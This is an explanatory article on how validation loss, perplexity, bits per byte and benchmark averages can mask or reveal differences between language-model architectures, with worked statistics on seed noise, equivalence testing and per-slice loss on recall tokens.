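# What validation loss and benchmark scores can and cannot show about models with different architectures

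## What validation loss and benchmark scores measure

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers compare language models mostly by validation loss and benchmark scores. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A benchmark score is usually the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a fixed test. Both can be calculated without examining how a model works inside, so researchers can use them to compare models with different architectures (an architecture is the fixed design of a network, as opposed to the weights that training sets). Some of these comparisons show equal or nearly equal results.

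Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, got several near-ties at once. They trained five models of roughly 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of the same web text. One used softmax attention, the mechanism of the standard Transformer, which keeps every earlier token available for lookup. The other four compress everything earlier into a memory of constant size. On about 98% of the held-out tokens, the softmax model had a loss of 2.39 nats per token, and the other four landed between 0.02 below and 0.04 above it. (The remaining tokens, which complete a rare word pair from earlier in the text, came out less evenly.)

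The five models' similar results could mean that architecture hardly matters, that all five networks learned the same thing, or only that the measurement was too coarse to tell them apart. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing what validation loss and benchmark scores measure.

### Validation loss and perplexity

For a held-out text of N tokens, x_1 to x_N, the validation loss is

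L = −(1/N) × [ln p(x_1) + ln p(x_2 | x_1) + … + ln p(x_N | x_1, …, x_(N−1))]

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the text "the cat sat", and suppose that a model gives 0.5 to "the", 0.25 to "cat" and 0.1 to "sat". The three negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. They add up to 4.38, and a third of that is 1.46 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A second model that gives 0.1 to "the", 0.25 to "cat" and 0.5 to "sat" has exactly the same loss, although it does badly where the first does well.

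Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines it for many documents as the exponential of the negative of their total log-probability divided by their total number of tokens. In the example, perplexity is 4.3, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

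Validation sets mix text from different sources. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) averages the loss over eleven sources, including Reddit, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and program code. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that the small validation set used in training Olmo 3, which draws on the same sources, has 18,523 documents. On the eleven-source average, the 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo Hybrid* had a loss of 2.14 nats and its Transformer counterpart, Olmo 3 7B, had 2.17, or perplexities of about 8.5 and 8.8. Whether a difference of 0.03 nats is large depends partly on how much the loss would change if someone trained the same model again.

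### A distance without a direction

Some of the loss is nobody's fault. After "the food was", several words are possible, and even a perfect predictor would often give the actual next word a modest probability. To separate this part from the model's own error, write q for the true distribution of the next token in a given context and p for the model's distribution. The expected loss is −Σ q(x) ln p(x). Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) ln q(x) splits it in two:

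expected loss = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the text, a measure of its unpredictability, and no model's loss can fall below it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode text with a code built for the wrong distribution. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so training on next-token loss pushes a model towards the true distribution. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the same identity to make this point. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) applies the split to whole sequences, dividing the divergence by the sequence length.

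As Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) point out in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, nobody knows the true distribution of human language, so nobody can compute either term exactly. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimate that the entropy of their 10,000 test texts is about 0.71 bits per byte, where a byte is one character of plain English text. Comparing two models on the same text doesn't require this estimate, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels. Two models with equal expected losses therefore have equal KL divergences from the true distribution.

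Two models can diverge equally from the true distribution and still make different predictions. Suppose that in some context the next word is "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. Model A assigns a probability of 0.8 to "tea" and 0.2 to "coffee", and model B does the reverse. Each has an expected loss of 0.92 nats, of which 0.69 is entropy and 0.22 is divergence. Yet the KL divergence from A to B is 0.83 nats, nearly four times the divergence from the true distribution to either model, and the two models have different most likely words. Models with zero divergence from the true distribution must agree because they both match it, but the more they diverge from it, the more they can differ from each other.

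Kishino and colleagues' method retains information that a single validation loss omits. They represent each model as a list of the log-probabilities it gives to the 10,000 texts, then subtract the list's mean, which is the model's average loss in other units. The resulting list shows which texts the model predicts better or worse than its average. They estimate the KL divergence between two models from the squared distance between these lists.

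### When the tokenizers differ

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between model families, so the N in the formula can differ for the same text. Suppose a model gives "the cat sat" the same probability as before, but its tokenizer cuts "sat" in two, making four tokens. The total loss is still 4.38 nats, but dividing it by four instead of three lowers the loss per token from 1.46 to 1.10 and the perplexity from 4.3 to 3.0, with no improvement in prediction.

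Tokenizer differences can reverse perplexity rankings. Taylor and McCoy, who proposed the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, counted the tokens in WikiText-2, a standard test text. The Llama 3 tokenizer produced 288,768 tokens and the Qwen tokenizer 299,008, about 3.5% more. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a lower, and so better, raw perplexity than Llama 3.2 1B, 9.80 to 10.20. When they divided Qwen's total loss by Llama's token count instead, Qwen's perplexity rose to 10.63, higher than Llama's.

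The usual repair divides by something that belongs to the text, its length in bytes:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2)

"The cat sat" has eleven bytes, and both tokenizations now give a loss of 0.57 per byte. The conversion works because a test set contains the same information however it is segmented, as *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) points out. It is slightly inexact because the formula counts only the segmentation the tokenizer produces and ignores other token sequences that spell the same text. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language-model fit, reports that this typically makes a difference of less than 0.5%.

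*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) raises a more serious objection to calling bits per byte tokenizer-neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models that spread probability evenly over their vocabularies. A neutral measure would give these models equal scores, since none of them has learned anything, but their scores differed. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, and two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. This happens because a tokenizer learns its vocabulary from data, so common strings become single tokens and have a higher probability even before the network is trained. The paper also proves that no metric can at once reward only the true distribution, give equal predictions equal scores and make untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two properties,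 so it is a fair score for a tokenizer and a model taken together, but it cannot isolate the network's contribution. When comparing architectures, it is cleaner to give every model the same tokenizer, as *Paloma* recommends where possible and as Lindqvist and Orvieto did.

### What a benchmark average is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In many multiple-choice tests, as Biderman and colleagues describe, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in each candidate answer, given the question, and counts the candidate with the highest total as the model's choice. Longer answers tend to have lower totals, so evaluators often divide each total by the answer's length before comparing them. Other benchmarks have the model generate text. The evaluator then compares the text with a reference answer or, if it is code, runs it.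 Either way, each item is usually marked one or zero. Accuracy is the mean of these marks, and a benchmark average is the mean of several accuracies.

Both steps discard information. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three others 0.2 gets the same mark as one that gives the correct option 0.9. Loss can also vary widely while accuracy stays the same, as Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models show. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, their accuracy was 0.2295 at every vocabulary size, because they gave every option equal probability and the first was always selected. Their loss on the correct option labels ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte.

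Averaging over tests then lets gains cancel losses. Merrill and colleagues published these scores for their two models at the end of the main training run:

| Domain | Olmo 3 7B (Transformer) | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 |
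| Mean of the five | 49.5 | 50.8 |

The means differ by 1.3 points. Every single domain differs by more than that, and two of them in the opposite direction.

### Attention, fixed-state memory and hybrids

The architectures that matter most here differ in how they carry earlier tokens forward. In softmax attention, each layer turns every token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To produce the output at position t, the layer compares the current query q_t with the key k_i of each token so far and takes a weighted sum of the values:

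o_t = Σ_i w_i v_i, with w_i proportional to exp(q_t · k_i) and the weights adding up to 1

The exponential gives much more weight to a key that matches slightly better. A dot product larger by 5 makes the weight about 148 times larger, so the layer can pick out one token from thousands almost exactly. To do this, it has to store every key and value, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

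Linear attention drops the exponential. The sum then collapses into a matrix S of fixed size, which the layer updates at each token and reads with the query:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T, and o_t = S_t^T q_t

Each token writes its value into the matrix "under" its key. If all keys are at right angles to one another, reading with a key returns its value intact. A space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions, however, and beyond that the stored values start to blend. Models that work this way, fixed-state models for short, therefore need some means of clearing space. Lindqvist and Orvieto set out the two main ones. A forget gate shrinks the old memory before each write:

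S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T

With α fixed at 0.9, about 35% of an entry survives ten steps, though in practice the network computes α from the input and can hold it near 1. The delta rule is more selective:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

For a key of length 1, reading the new memory with k_t returns (1 − β_t) times the old value plus β_t times the new one. When β_t = 1, the layer overwrites the value stored under that key and leaves values stored under keys at right angles to it unchanged. Most of the mechanisms that recur in this literature combine these parts. Mamba-2 has one decay factor per head (a head is one of several copies of the mechanism running in parallel in a layer), and gated linear attention has one per channel. DeltaNet uses the delta rule alone. Gated DeltaNet adds one decay factor per head to the delta rule, and Kimi Delta Attention adds one per channel.

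Merrill and colleagues calculate that for a text of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in the Olmo 3 configuration stores 512 MiB in memory, while one of their Gated DeltaNet layers stores 1.05 MiB regardless of the text's length.

Hybrids mix full-attention layers with layers that need less compute, which either keep a fixed-size state or limit attention to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid, for example, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Hybrids have become more common. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 in its hand-picked inventory as hybrids, and none from 2022 or 2023. The two kinds of layer may also specialise. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrids the linear-attention layers help build the query and the softmax layers carry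 out the lookup. A pure Transformer has no linear-attention layers, so it cannot divide the work in this way.

### Five claims behind a tie

Somebody who reports that two such models "perform the same" could mean any of the following.

1. No difference detected: the experiment found no gap that stands out from the variation between training runs and test samples.
2. Equal average performance: the real gap in mean loss or mean accuracy is smaller than a margin that the investigators agreed in advance to treat as unimportant.
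3. Same answers: on each individual input, the two models give the same output or nearly the same probabilities.
4. Matching representations: the vectors of activations that the two networks produce for the same inputs correspond, up to some stated transformation such as a rotation.
5. Same algorithm: the two networks get from input to output by the same steps, so that changing corresponding parts of each has corresponding effects.

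## When a difference is smaller than the noise

The first two claims in this list sound alike but need different evidence. "The difference is small" describes the models, whereas "We found no difference" describes the result of an experiment, and a small enough experiment will nearly always give that result.

An ordinary significance test can support only the first statement. It assumes that the two models are equally good on average and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If that probability is above 5%, researchers usually report no significant difference. This can happen either because the gap is negligible or because the measurement was too rough to reveal a gap that matters, and the test result doesn't show which. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one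 stored with less precise weights) was equivalent to its original. None of them specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

### Where the variation comes from

A benchmark is a sample from all the questions that its makers could have written. If a model would answer a share p of those correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between the score and p. For a model that scores 70% on 1,000 questions, this is 1.4 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to quantify and report this imprecision.

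A model that generates its answers by random sampling can answer the same question differently on another attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Averaging over repeated attempts at the same questions reduces only the prediction noise. Comparing two models question by question can reduce data noise, because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both models. This sometimes makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

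On short tests, prediction noise can outweigh every other influence on the score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across repetitions. The deviations were largest on the two shortest tests. One of these, AIME'24, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Multiple-choice tests marked by log-probability don't have this noise because they involve no sampling.

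Seed noise arises because a network starts training from random weights and usually sees its data in a random order, so two runs with different seeds end with different losses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the size of this noise for models of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Across five runs in which both the initial weights and the data order varied, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 nats. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did, so either source alone produces nearly the whole spread.

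These figures give a rough scale for judging the 0.03-nat gap between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 7B. If the Olmo models had the same seed noise, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 0.0082 × √2, or about 0.012 nats, and the observed gap would be about 2.6 times that. But the Olmo models are over twenty times larger and were trained on far more text, so their seed noise could be quite different.

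Benchmark accuracy tends to be less stable than loss. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, by 3 on a test of yes-or-no questions, and by 1 to 3 on most others. They varied by 9 on FDA, where the model generates answers to questions about a document. Scores still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

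Seed noise also differs between benchmarks within one experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models of 3 billion parameters on synthetic data before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the baseline's scores varied by 1.6 points. The gains on LAMBADA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, were large with every seed.

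Researchers who train each model once can mistake this noise for a finding. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe making this mistake in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They were fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, saw almost no gain in accuracy, blamed the training data and built five more datasets. They then ran one recipe with three different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference between recipes that they had interpreted from single runs was smaller than this 7.7-point range. The error bar for a test of this size, 3.4 points either way, covers only the choice of questions, so it had not revealed the variation between training runs.

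Scores also depend on when training stops. Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that MMLU accuracy in its runs fluctuated by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the next. On another benchmark, the curves of two competing designs crossed so often that only a moving average over five checkpoints could separate them. A table of final scores doesn't show these fluctuations.

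The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can also create or hide a gap between designs, though it isn't random. If a researcher tunes it for a new design but leaves the old one at a default, the new design gets an advantage that has nothing to do with architecture. Allen-Zhu points to a parallel in research on optimizers, the procedures that update the weights. Their inventors had reported savings of 29–50% of training over the standard method. When Wen and colleagues compared one leading family with well-tuned baselines at 1.2 billion parameters, they found savings of at most 9%. Tuning also carries a smaller risk, because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, so both designs should get the same number of tries.

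### The signal-to-noise ratio of a benchmark

Since benchmarks differ so much in stability, it helps to know which of them can separate models at all. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, defined two quantities for this. Signal measures how far apart different models score when they have had similar amounts of training compute:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

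Noise measures how much the score of one model moves near the end of its training:

noise = standard deviation of the score over the last n checkpoints / mean of those scores

If a group of models scores between 40 and 50 with a mean of 45, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints, then the signal is 10/45, or 0.22, the noise is 0.5/45, or 0.011, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

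Noise between checkpoints can be measured without an extra training run. To test whether it could replace seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with both (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation), so a benchmark that is noisy in one way is usually noisy in the others. But the noises can still differ in size, so getting an error bar for a particular pair of architectures still requires repeating the training.

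Heineman and colleagues compared models trained on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether small models (60 to 750 million parameters) ranked in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the order matched. Their main result was that the ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well (R² = 0.63), while neither signal nor noise did so alone. The models differed in their training data, so applying this result to differences in architecture is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

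Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints, for both small and large models, raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test, which suggests that a longer test isn't always more precise. Some of the discarded subjects were probably flawed. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

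Replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer had the largest effect. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of predicting their ranking from 150-million-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
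| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

GSM8K, with a ratio of 1.2, ranked the small models no better than chance, largely because models of this size can solve hardly any of its problems. Bits per byte still measures how close they come to solving them.

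### Showing that a difference is small

To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher first chooses the equivalence margin m, the largest gap in either direction that counts as unimportant. The researcher then reverses the usual starting assumption, assuming that the true difference Δ satisfies |Δ| ≥ m and looking for evidence against that. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject Δ ≤ −m and the other to reject Δ ≥ m, each at the 5% level. Both succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −m and m. (It is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.) *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof. A measurement too rough to give an interval that narrow does not establish equivalence.

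The margin needs a justification from outside the data. That translation study used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human annotators. A researcher can also calculate from the data the smallest margin that a result would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports these margins only as bounds that rule out larger effects. One bound, at 0.43 standard deviations, was so wide that the paper classes the result as inconclusive.

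Two models can differ detectably and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, shows this with languages instead of architectures. Twelve models passed an equivalence test between the two languages with a margin of 10 points, but a paired test also detected a difference of at most 4.8 points for four of them. Whether those four count as performing the same in both languages depends on whether the reader accepts a 10-point margin.

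Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, applied the method to the validation loss of mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. They trained five router designs with three seeds each, in models of about 80 million parameters, and set a margin of 0.03 nats, about 1 point of perplexity for these models. All ten pairs of designs passed. Six of the differences were still detectable, and the largest was 0.023 nats, so that pair would have failed at a margin of 0.02. A conventional router with about five times as many routing parameters was 0.033 nats better than the best of the five, which is evidence that the experiment could detect a difference of this size.

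Ternovtsii and Bilak's confidence intervals, however, account for the choice of validation text but not the choice of seed. They calculated the intervals by resampling 50 batches of validation text, which gave a typical width of ±0.008 nats, but two seeds of a single design differed by 0.013. All 15 runs had perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72, so the conclusion is plausible, but the formal test applies only to the particular networks they trained, not to the designs in general.

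For benchmark accuracy, Singh works out how many questions an equivalence test needs. When both models answer the same questions, what matters is the share p_d on which one is right and the other wrong:

n = [(1.645 + 0.84) × √p_d / m]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. Compressed models typically differ from their originals in this way on 14% of MMLU questions, which gives 8,656 questions for a one-point margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula somewhat underestimates the number needed, because the 0.84 assumes that only one of the two tests can fail, with a 20% chance. If the true difference is zero, either test can fail, and an 80% chance of passing both requires 1.28 instead of 0.84, or about 12,000 questions. Models with different architectures may well disagree on more questions than a model and its compressed copy do, in which case comparing them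 would require even more questions.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a Transformer scores 62.0% and a fixed-state model 62.4% on a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions, the size of MMLU. The research team agreed beforehand to ignore differences of up to one point.

Each score has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 14,042), or 0.41 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference of 0.4 has a standard error of √(0.41² + 0.41²), or 0.58. The 95% interval, 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.58, runs from −0.7 to 1.5. It contains zero, so the team has detected no difference. The 90% interval, which is used to test equivalence, runs from −0.6 to 1.4. It extends past one point, so the team hasn't shown equivalence either.

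Comparing the models question by question could change the second verdict. If 14% of the questions are answered correctly by exactly one of the two models, the 90% interval shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.9, which fits inside the margin. At 25%, the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.1, which doesn't fit. The two published scores don't show what this percentage is.

Even a successful test would apply only to these two sets of weights. A claim about the two architectures has to take seed noise into account. Suppose that the standard deviation s between seeds is 0.8 points for each architecture. The difference between the averages of n runs of each then has a standard error of s√(2/n). To detect a true gap d at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it), d must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

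n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Detecting a gap of one point takes 2 × 7.84 × 0.64, or about ten, runs of each model. Detecting a gap of 0.4 points takes 63. With a single run of each, seed noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 1.1 points, and adding questions to the benchmark would not reduce it.

Showing that two models are equivalent takes no fewer runs than showing that they differ. An 80% chance of showing equivalence at the one-point margin requires about eleven runs of each model if the true gap is zero, and about 22 if it is 0.4 points.

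In practice the team would also have to estimate s. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points from their three Greek runs, but the 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that, at 90% power, detecting their largest effect (6.3 points) would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training 0.5-billion-parameter models, with three seeds each. On each of four measures, the methods' averages differed by 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, and the worst run of one method beat the best run of the other.

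### The Canon layers

Allen-Zhu's work on Canon layers shows what a missed difference looks like. A Canon layer lets each token take in information directly from the three tokens before it. If h_t is the vector at position t, the layer replaces it with

h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_(t−1) + w_2 ⊙ h_(t−2) + w_3 ⊙ h_(t−3)

where training sets the weights w, and ⊙ means that each coordinate has its own weight. Allen-Zhu inserts the layer at four points in every Transformer block, before and inside both the attention and the feed-forward part. The additions make up 0.15% of a Transformer's parameters or less. In models of under 100 million parameters trained on artificial tasks, such as following a chain of links between items, they helped a great deal. Transformers with Canon layers could follow chains two to four times as long.

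Part 4.1 then tested Canon layers in models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text, a common scale for academic studies. Transformers with and without the layers had comparable benchmark scores, and the gains were generally smaller than the variation between seeds. Most of the fixed-state models also had similar scores. Only clearly weaker variants stood out, such as gated linear attention without any short-range mixing of tokens. A reader could easily have concluded that the layers were useless outside artificial tasks.

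Part 4.2 repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 64 training runs. Sixteen were Llama-type Transformers, half of them with Canon layers. They covered four settings (1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and 1.3 billion on 2 trillion), with two learning rates each. The other 48 were fixed-state models trained on 1 trillion tokens. These were Mamba2, GLA5 (an improved gated linear attention) and GDN2 (an improved Gated DeltaNet), each with and without Canon layers, at three sizes and two or three learning rates. Each pair of models with and without Canon layers used the same data in the same order, the same seed and the same tokenizer. Allen-Zhu also gave the three fixed-state designs equal memory sizes and the same division of parameters between layers. He tested every final model on retrieval and on 13 standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

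This time the gain appeared in every setting. The table shows the Transformer results, using the better of the two learning rates for each benchmark.

| Parameters and tokens | 13-benchmark average, plain | With Canon | MMLU, plain | With Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
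| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

The result holds whichever learning rate is used for each model. On the 13-benchmark average, the worst run with Canon beat the best run without it in all four settings, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and Canon won all eight comparisons at equal learning rates. If the layers had no effect and each comparison were a fair coin toss, the chance of Canon winning all eight would be 1 in 256. The learning curves also show that, at 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the plain model's final MMLU accuracy with about 28% fewer tokens.

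So the earlier null result was not evidence that Canon layers don't work. It is less clear why the two experiments differed. The larger one used at least ten times as many tokens, but it also used a better dataset, in which language models had rewritten much of the text, and Allen-Zhu says it is impossible to tell from the runs which change mattered. Part 4.2 also did not measure seed noise at this scale. One run with 8 billion parameters costs roughly $100,000, so ten runs each of two models would cost $2 million. Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead. This tests whether a result holds under different settings, but two learning rates with one seed provide little information about how much the scores would vary across seeds. The gain may have grown with longer training, or the noise may have shrunk.

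The Canon Transformers also apply rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are, to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, unlike the plain Transformers. In the smaller experiments, this seemed to work better once Canon layers were present. The large runs therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the Canon layers and how much from the change in position encoding.

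In the same 64 runs, without Canon, GDN2 scored higher than GLA5 on the 13-benchmark average at every size, by up to 1.1 points. With Canon, the two were within 0.3 points of each other, and their training losses nearly coincided. Both models read the same batches in the same order, so even the small rises and falls in their loss curves lined up, which makes the curves a much more sensitive comparison than the final scores. Allen-Zhu concludes that GLA5 matches GDN2, and that much of the benefit of GDN2's more elaborate memory update had come from short-range mixing of tokens. This is well supported for training loss but less so for benchmark accuracy, because the study set no equivalence margin and GDN2 still led by a point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. That lead is smaller than the 2 to 3 points by which MMLU scores moved between checkpoints.

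## How an average loss hides errors on rare tokens

Two models can differ greatly in ability even when their validation losses are exactly equal and measured without noise. The loss is an average over tokens, so each kind of token counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Being far worse at something the text rarely requires can therefore raise a model's average loss only slightly.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model makes a confident mistake on an input while its average loss on that input gets arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a model copies a 10,000-token contract and predicts nearly all the tokens with near certainty, but gives one correct digit in the price a probability of only 1 in 22,000. The loss on that digit is 10 nats, which adds only 0.001 nats per token to the average loss over the contract.

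To look behind the average, researchers sort the held-out tokens into groups, or slices, and calculate the loss on each. If slice s holds a share w_s of the tokens, and models A and B have mean losses A_s and B_s on it, the difference between their overall losses is

L_B − L_A = Σ_s w_s (B_s − A_s)

The formula is exact if every token belongs to exactly one slice. A slice with 2% of the tokens and a gap of 0.5 nats adds 0.01 nats to the total, about as much as a gap of 0.01 nats across all the other tokens. The shares depend only on how often each kind of token occurs in the validation text, which may not match how much that kind matters to a user. Someone who asks questions about a long report needs the model to look things up constantly, but ordinary web text seldom requires this.

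### Word pairs that appeared earlier

To find tokens that a model must look back in the text to predict, Lindqvist and Orvieto searched a held-out sample of 16 million tokens for repeated pairs of adjacent tokens. They selected the second token of a pair if the pair had already appeared in the same text and was rare in the corpus (at most 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens). For example, if an article introduces a surveyor named Ottoline Marsh, a model can predict "Marsh" after the next "Ottoline" by retrieving the earlier mention. The model is unlikely to have memorised the pair in training because it is so rare. These "recall tokens" made up 1.7% of the sample.

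The table gives the softmax model's loss in nats and how much each fixed-state model's loss differs from it. A positive difference means the fixed-state model was worse.

| Slice | Share of tokens | Softmax loss | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 1–511 tokens back | 1.42% | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Recall, 512 or more tokens back | 0.29% | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
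| All other tokens | 98.3% | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Over both distances together, Kimi Delta Attention was 0.12 nats worse than softmax attention on recall tokens. Its overall difference from softmax is therefore

0.983 × (−0.02) + 0.017 × 0.12 = −0.0197 + 0.0020 ≈ −0.018 nats

Kimi Delta Attention has the lower validation loss, although its recall is worse at both distances. Its loss on recall tokens could exceed the other model's by about 1.15 nats, almost ten times the current gap, before the two averages were equal.

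The deficit at long distances barely changes the average loss. A gap of 0.33 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability 28% lower than softmax attention does. But only 0.29% of tokens are affected, so the gap adds about 0.001 nats to the mean. The seed noise in *Pre-training under infinite compute* was eight times as large. If the noise here were the same size, a researcher would need about a thousand training runs of each design to detect the difference in mean loss.

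To find out what makes these tokens hard, Lindqvist and Orvieto compared the loss on rare tokens at their first and second mentions. At the first mention, there is no earlier mention to retrieve, and the fixed-state models' loss was within 0.06 nats of softmax attention's. At a second mention at least 512 tokens later, their loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than softmax attention's if the same token preceded both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher if a different token did. Softmax attention's advantage is therefore largest when the text contains an exact cue for retrieving something far back.

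These comparisons rest on one training run per design. All four gaps use the same softmax run as their baseline, so if that run was unusually good at recall, all four would be too large. The models also differ slightly in their number of parameters. But other groups have found the same weakness in other models, so the result is unlikely to be an accident.

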